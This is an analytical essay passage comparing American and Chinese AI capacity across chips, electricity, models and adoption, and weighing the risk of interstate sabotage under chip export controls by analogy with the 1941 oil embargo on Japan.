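The American lead varies enormously between the stages that run from making chips to using AI.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the leading chip designer, 2026 (million H100-equivalents) | 23 | 0.9 |
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Spare electricity for data centers, 2030 (gigawatts) | Less than 140 | 280, or the equivalent of 110 with Chinese chips |
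| Best models, months behind the leader since 2023 | 0 | 3 to 14 |
| Share of open-model downloads on Hugging Face, 2025 | 31% | 41% |
| AI revenue of leading companies (OpenAI and Anthropic together = 100) | 100 | About 10 |

McGuire's argument rests on the first row and Rhodium's largely on the third, and both can be right. China is limited by chips now, and spare electricity cannot make up for the shortage. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. If China eventually makes enough good chips, it could install them quickly, while American developers might still be waiting for power. But American companies could also have new power stations by then.

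The United States also faces chip shortages. The American think tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip production now limits the world's AI buildout, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Until American companies can buy all the chips they want, some of China's advantage in electricity will make little difference.

Model quality complicates both arguments. American companies spent about five times as much as Chinese companies on data centers in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, but Chinese developers narrowed the gap in model capability. They used more efficient designs, rented or smuggled compute, and distillation, the training of a model on a better model's answers. Distillation works only while someone else has a better model to copy, so a small gap in quality does not show that China could lead with its present compute.

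Use is the hardest stage to measure. Chinese companies give away their best models, while most leading American models are not available to download, so download counts make China look ahead and revenue makes the United States look ahead. Neither figure measures how many factories or army units rely on AI, which a planner comparing fielded power would most want to know.

### Chinese views of American capacity

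Chinese AI executives have generally acknowledged the American lead. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China lagged mainly in compute, and that this caused its gaps in talent, models and applications. He said the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions and "far from being able to train" anything so large. Executives at Alibaba and Zhipu AI had also blamed a lack of compute a few months earlier.

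Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, claims that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức reports in *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He gave no sales figures, and the lead means little if Nvidia's market share there has fallen to zero, as its chief executive says. Xu also admitted that each Huawei chip is weaker than Nvidia's, and said the company would not export many because it could not supply its customers at home.

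All these men had something to sell or money to raise, and none spoke for the Chinese government or army. Even so, their statements make it likely that Chinese leaders know of American strength. Those leaders could know the figures well and still misjudge what to do about them, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

China might also misjudge its own capacity. When its government turned away Nvidia chips that American rules allowed it to buy, McGuire thought it was probably bargaining for better ones, but he also considered that it might not fully understand how few chips Chinese factories could make. One good reason to refuse foreign chips is to guarantee Huawei a market, although this slows Chinese developers' work.

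### Where each side could be wrong

Misjudging the size of the economic base seems the least serious now of the four errors that distorted wartime forecasts. Both sides can see the wide gap in compute and China's large electricity supply. The Department of Commerce's low count of Chinese chips resembles the German undercount of Soviet divisions, but the stakes were lower because American companies were not relying on a quick victory.

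Speed is much harder to judge. The fivefold range in Rhodium's 2027 estimate comes from defect rates and allocation decisions that outsiders cannot observe. Forecasters in 1941 could estimate how long a tank factory would take to build because engineers already knew how to build one, but no Chinese company has yet shown that it can make advanced chips in large numbers without the best foreign machines.

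American observers may also underestimate China's will to turn its resources into AI capacity. McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that spending by China's cloud companies will stay largely flat to 2027, which he attributes to a shortage of chips. If he is right, low spending reflects scarcity and is a poor guide to what China would spend if chips became available. Chinese observers, in turn, cannot be sure that American spending will last, because it depends on investors who could lose patience. A wartime government could order tanks without expecting a profit, but cloud companies expect one from their data centers.

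American assessments are most open to doubt on China's ability to keep going under pressure. Export controls have clearly limited Chinese chip output, but the industry has redesigned chips around the memory it could get, linked thousands of weaker processors together, and adapted software to them. DeepSeek, for example, built its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. An analyst who only counts chips will therefore probably underestimate what China can do with them, although these measures have not closed the gap in compute and Epoch doubts that they will by 2030.

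### Would a closing window encourage sabotage?

Both countries could conclude from these figures that they have limited time to act. If the chip forecasts are right, China's relative position will be weak for several years, and it might fear that American developers will gain a decisive advantage in that time. If Rhodium is right about the 2030s, the United States might want to use its lead before China can make its own chips.

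In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this kind of fear could lead to sabotage, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

1. The first state to control superintelligence could dominate the others.
2. Its rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it succeed.
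3. They could do so with spies, cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centers.
4. Each state knows this, so none can safely make an open bid for dominance.

They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Critics doubt the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argue that AI progress offers no clear line for a rival to defend, is difficult to observe, and might survive an attack. Researchers at RAND raised similar doubts. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation would be devastating, while a cyberattack on a training run might set the victim back only a few weeks and still start a war.

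Analysts' trouble counting Huawei's chips supports the critics who doubt that states can observe a rival's AI progress. Chips are physical goods that appear in customs records, yet estimates for a single year differed by a factor of four. A secret training run would be far harder to track. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and then withheld it, so a rival watching public releases would have missed it. States that misjudge a rival's progress might attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

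Uncertainty about AI's benefits also gives China a reason to wait that Japan did not have. Japan's navy expected only to fall further behind, but China's leaders can hope that their chip industry will recover in the 2030s, and their AI policy emphasizes spreading cheap models through the economy rather than winning a single race. They would have less reason to wait if they came to believe the United States was close to a breakthrough that nobody could reverse. Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company 360, already warns of "one-way transparency", in which American AI finds weaknesses in Chinese software that China cannot see. He sells protection against such attacks, but Chinese officials may share his fear.

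### Chip controls and the oil embargo

American controls on chips resemble the 1941 oil embargo in some ways. Both cut off something the rival needed and could not quickly make for itself. Both depended on other countries, since the Dutch East Indies had the oil in 1941 and companies in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan supply much of the chip industry today. Both gave the target a reason to act before its position got worse.

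The greatest difference between an embargo on chips and the oil embargo on Japan is that chips can be reused. The Japanese fleet would eventually have stopped for lack of oil, whereas China can keep using every data center it has already built, although they become outdated within a few years. China's armed forces and most of its economy also run without the newest AI chips.

China's stockpile of foreign memory fits the comparison better, because Huawei uses it up as it makes chips, much as Japan drew down its oil. But Japan had hardly any oil of its own, while Chinese memory production is growing fast. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, could increase the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

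The controls are also much leakier than the embargo, and American policy has moved back and forth. In January 2026 the United States began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so a million would exceed the total processing power of Huawei's output for the year. In 1941 the United States set terms for resuming trade that Japan's leaders would not accept. McGuire describes the purpose of the chip controls as keeping the largest possible American lead in AI, so China has not been given an ultimatum, though it also has no obvious concession to make.

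Japan tried to solve its oil shortage by seizing oil fields. China could not expect to secure its chip supply by seizing Taiwan's factories, which depend on foreign machines, materials and maintenance. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. China can also retaliate without war. In October 2025 it announced export controls on magnets and other products that contain even traces of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed them for a year under a trade truce.

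China's position would more closely resemble Japan's in the autumn of 1941 if Congress passed the MATCH Act, which it was considering in August 2026. The bill would press allies to stop servicing the advanced machines already in Chinese chip factories. Without spare parts and maintenance, those machines would gradually fail, and China, like Japan in 1941, would be losing capacity it already had.
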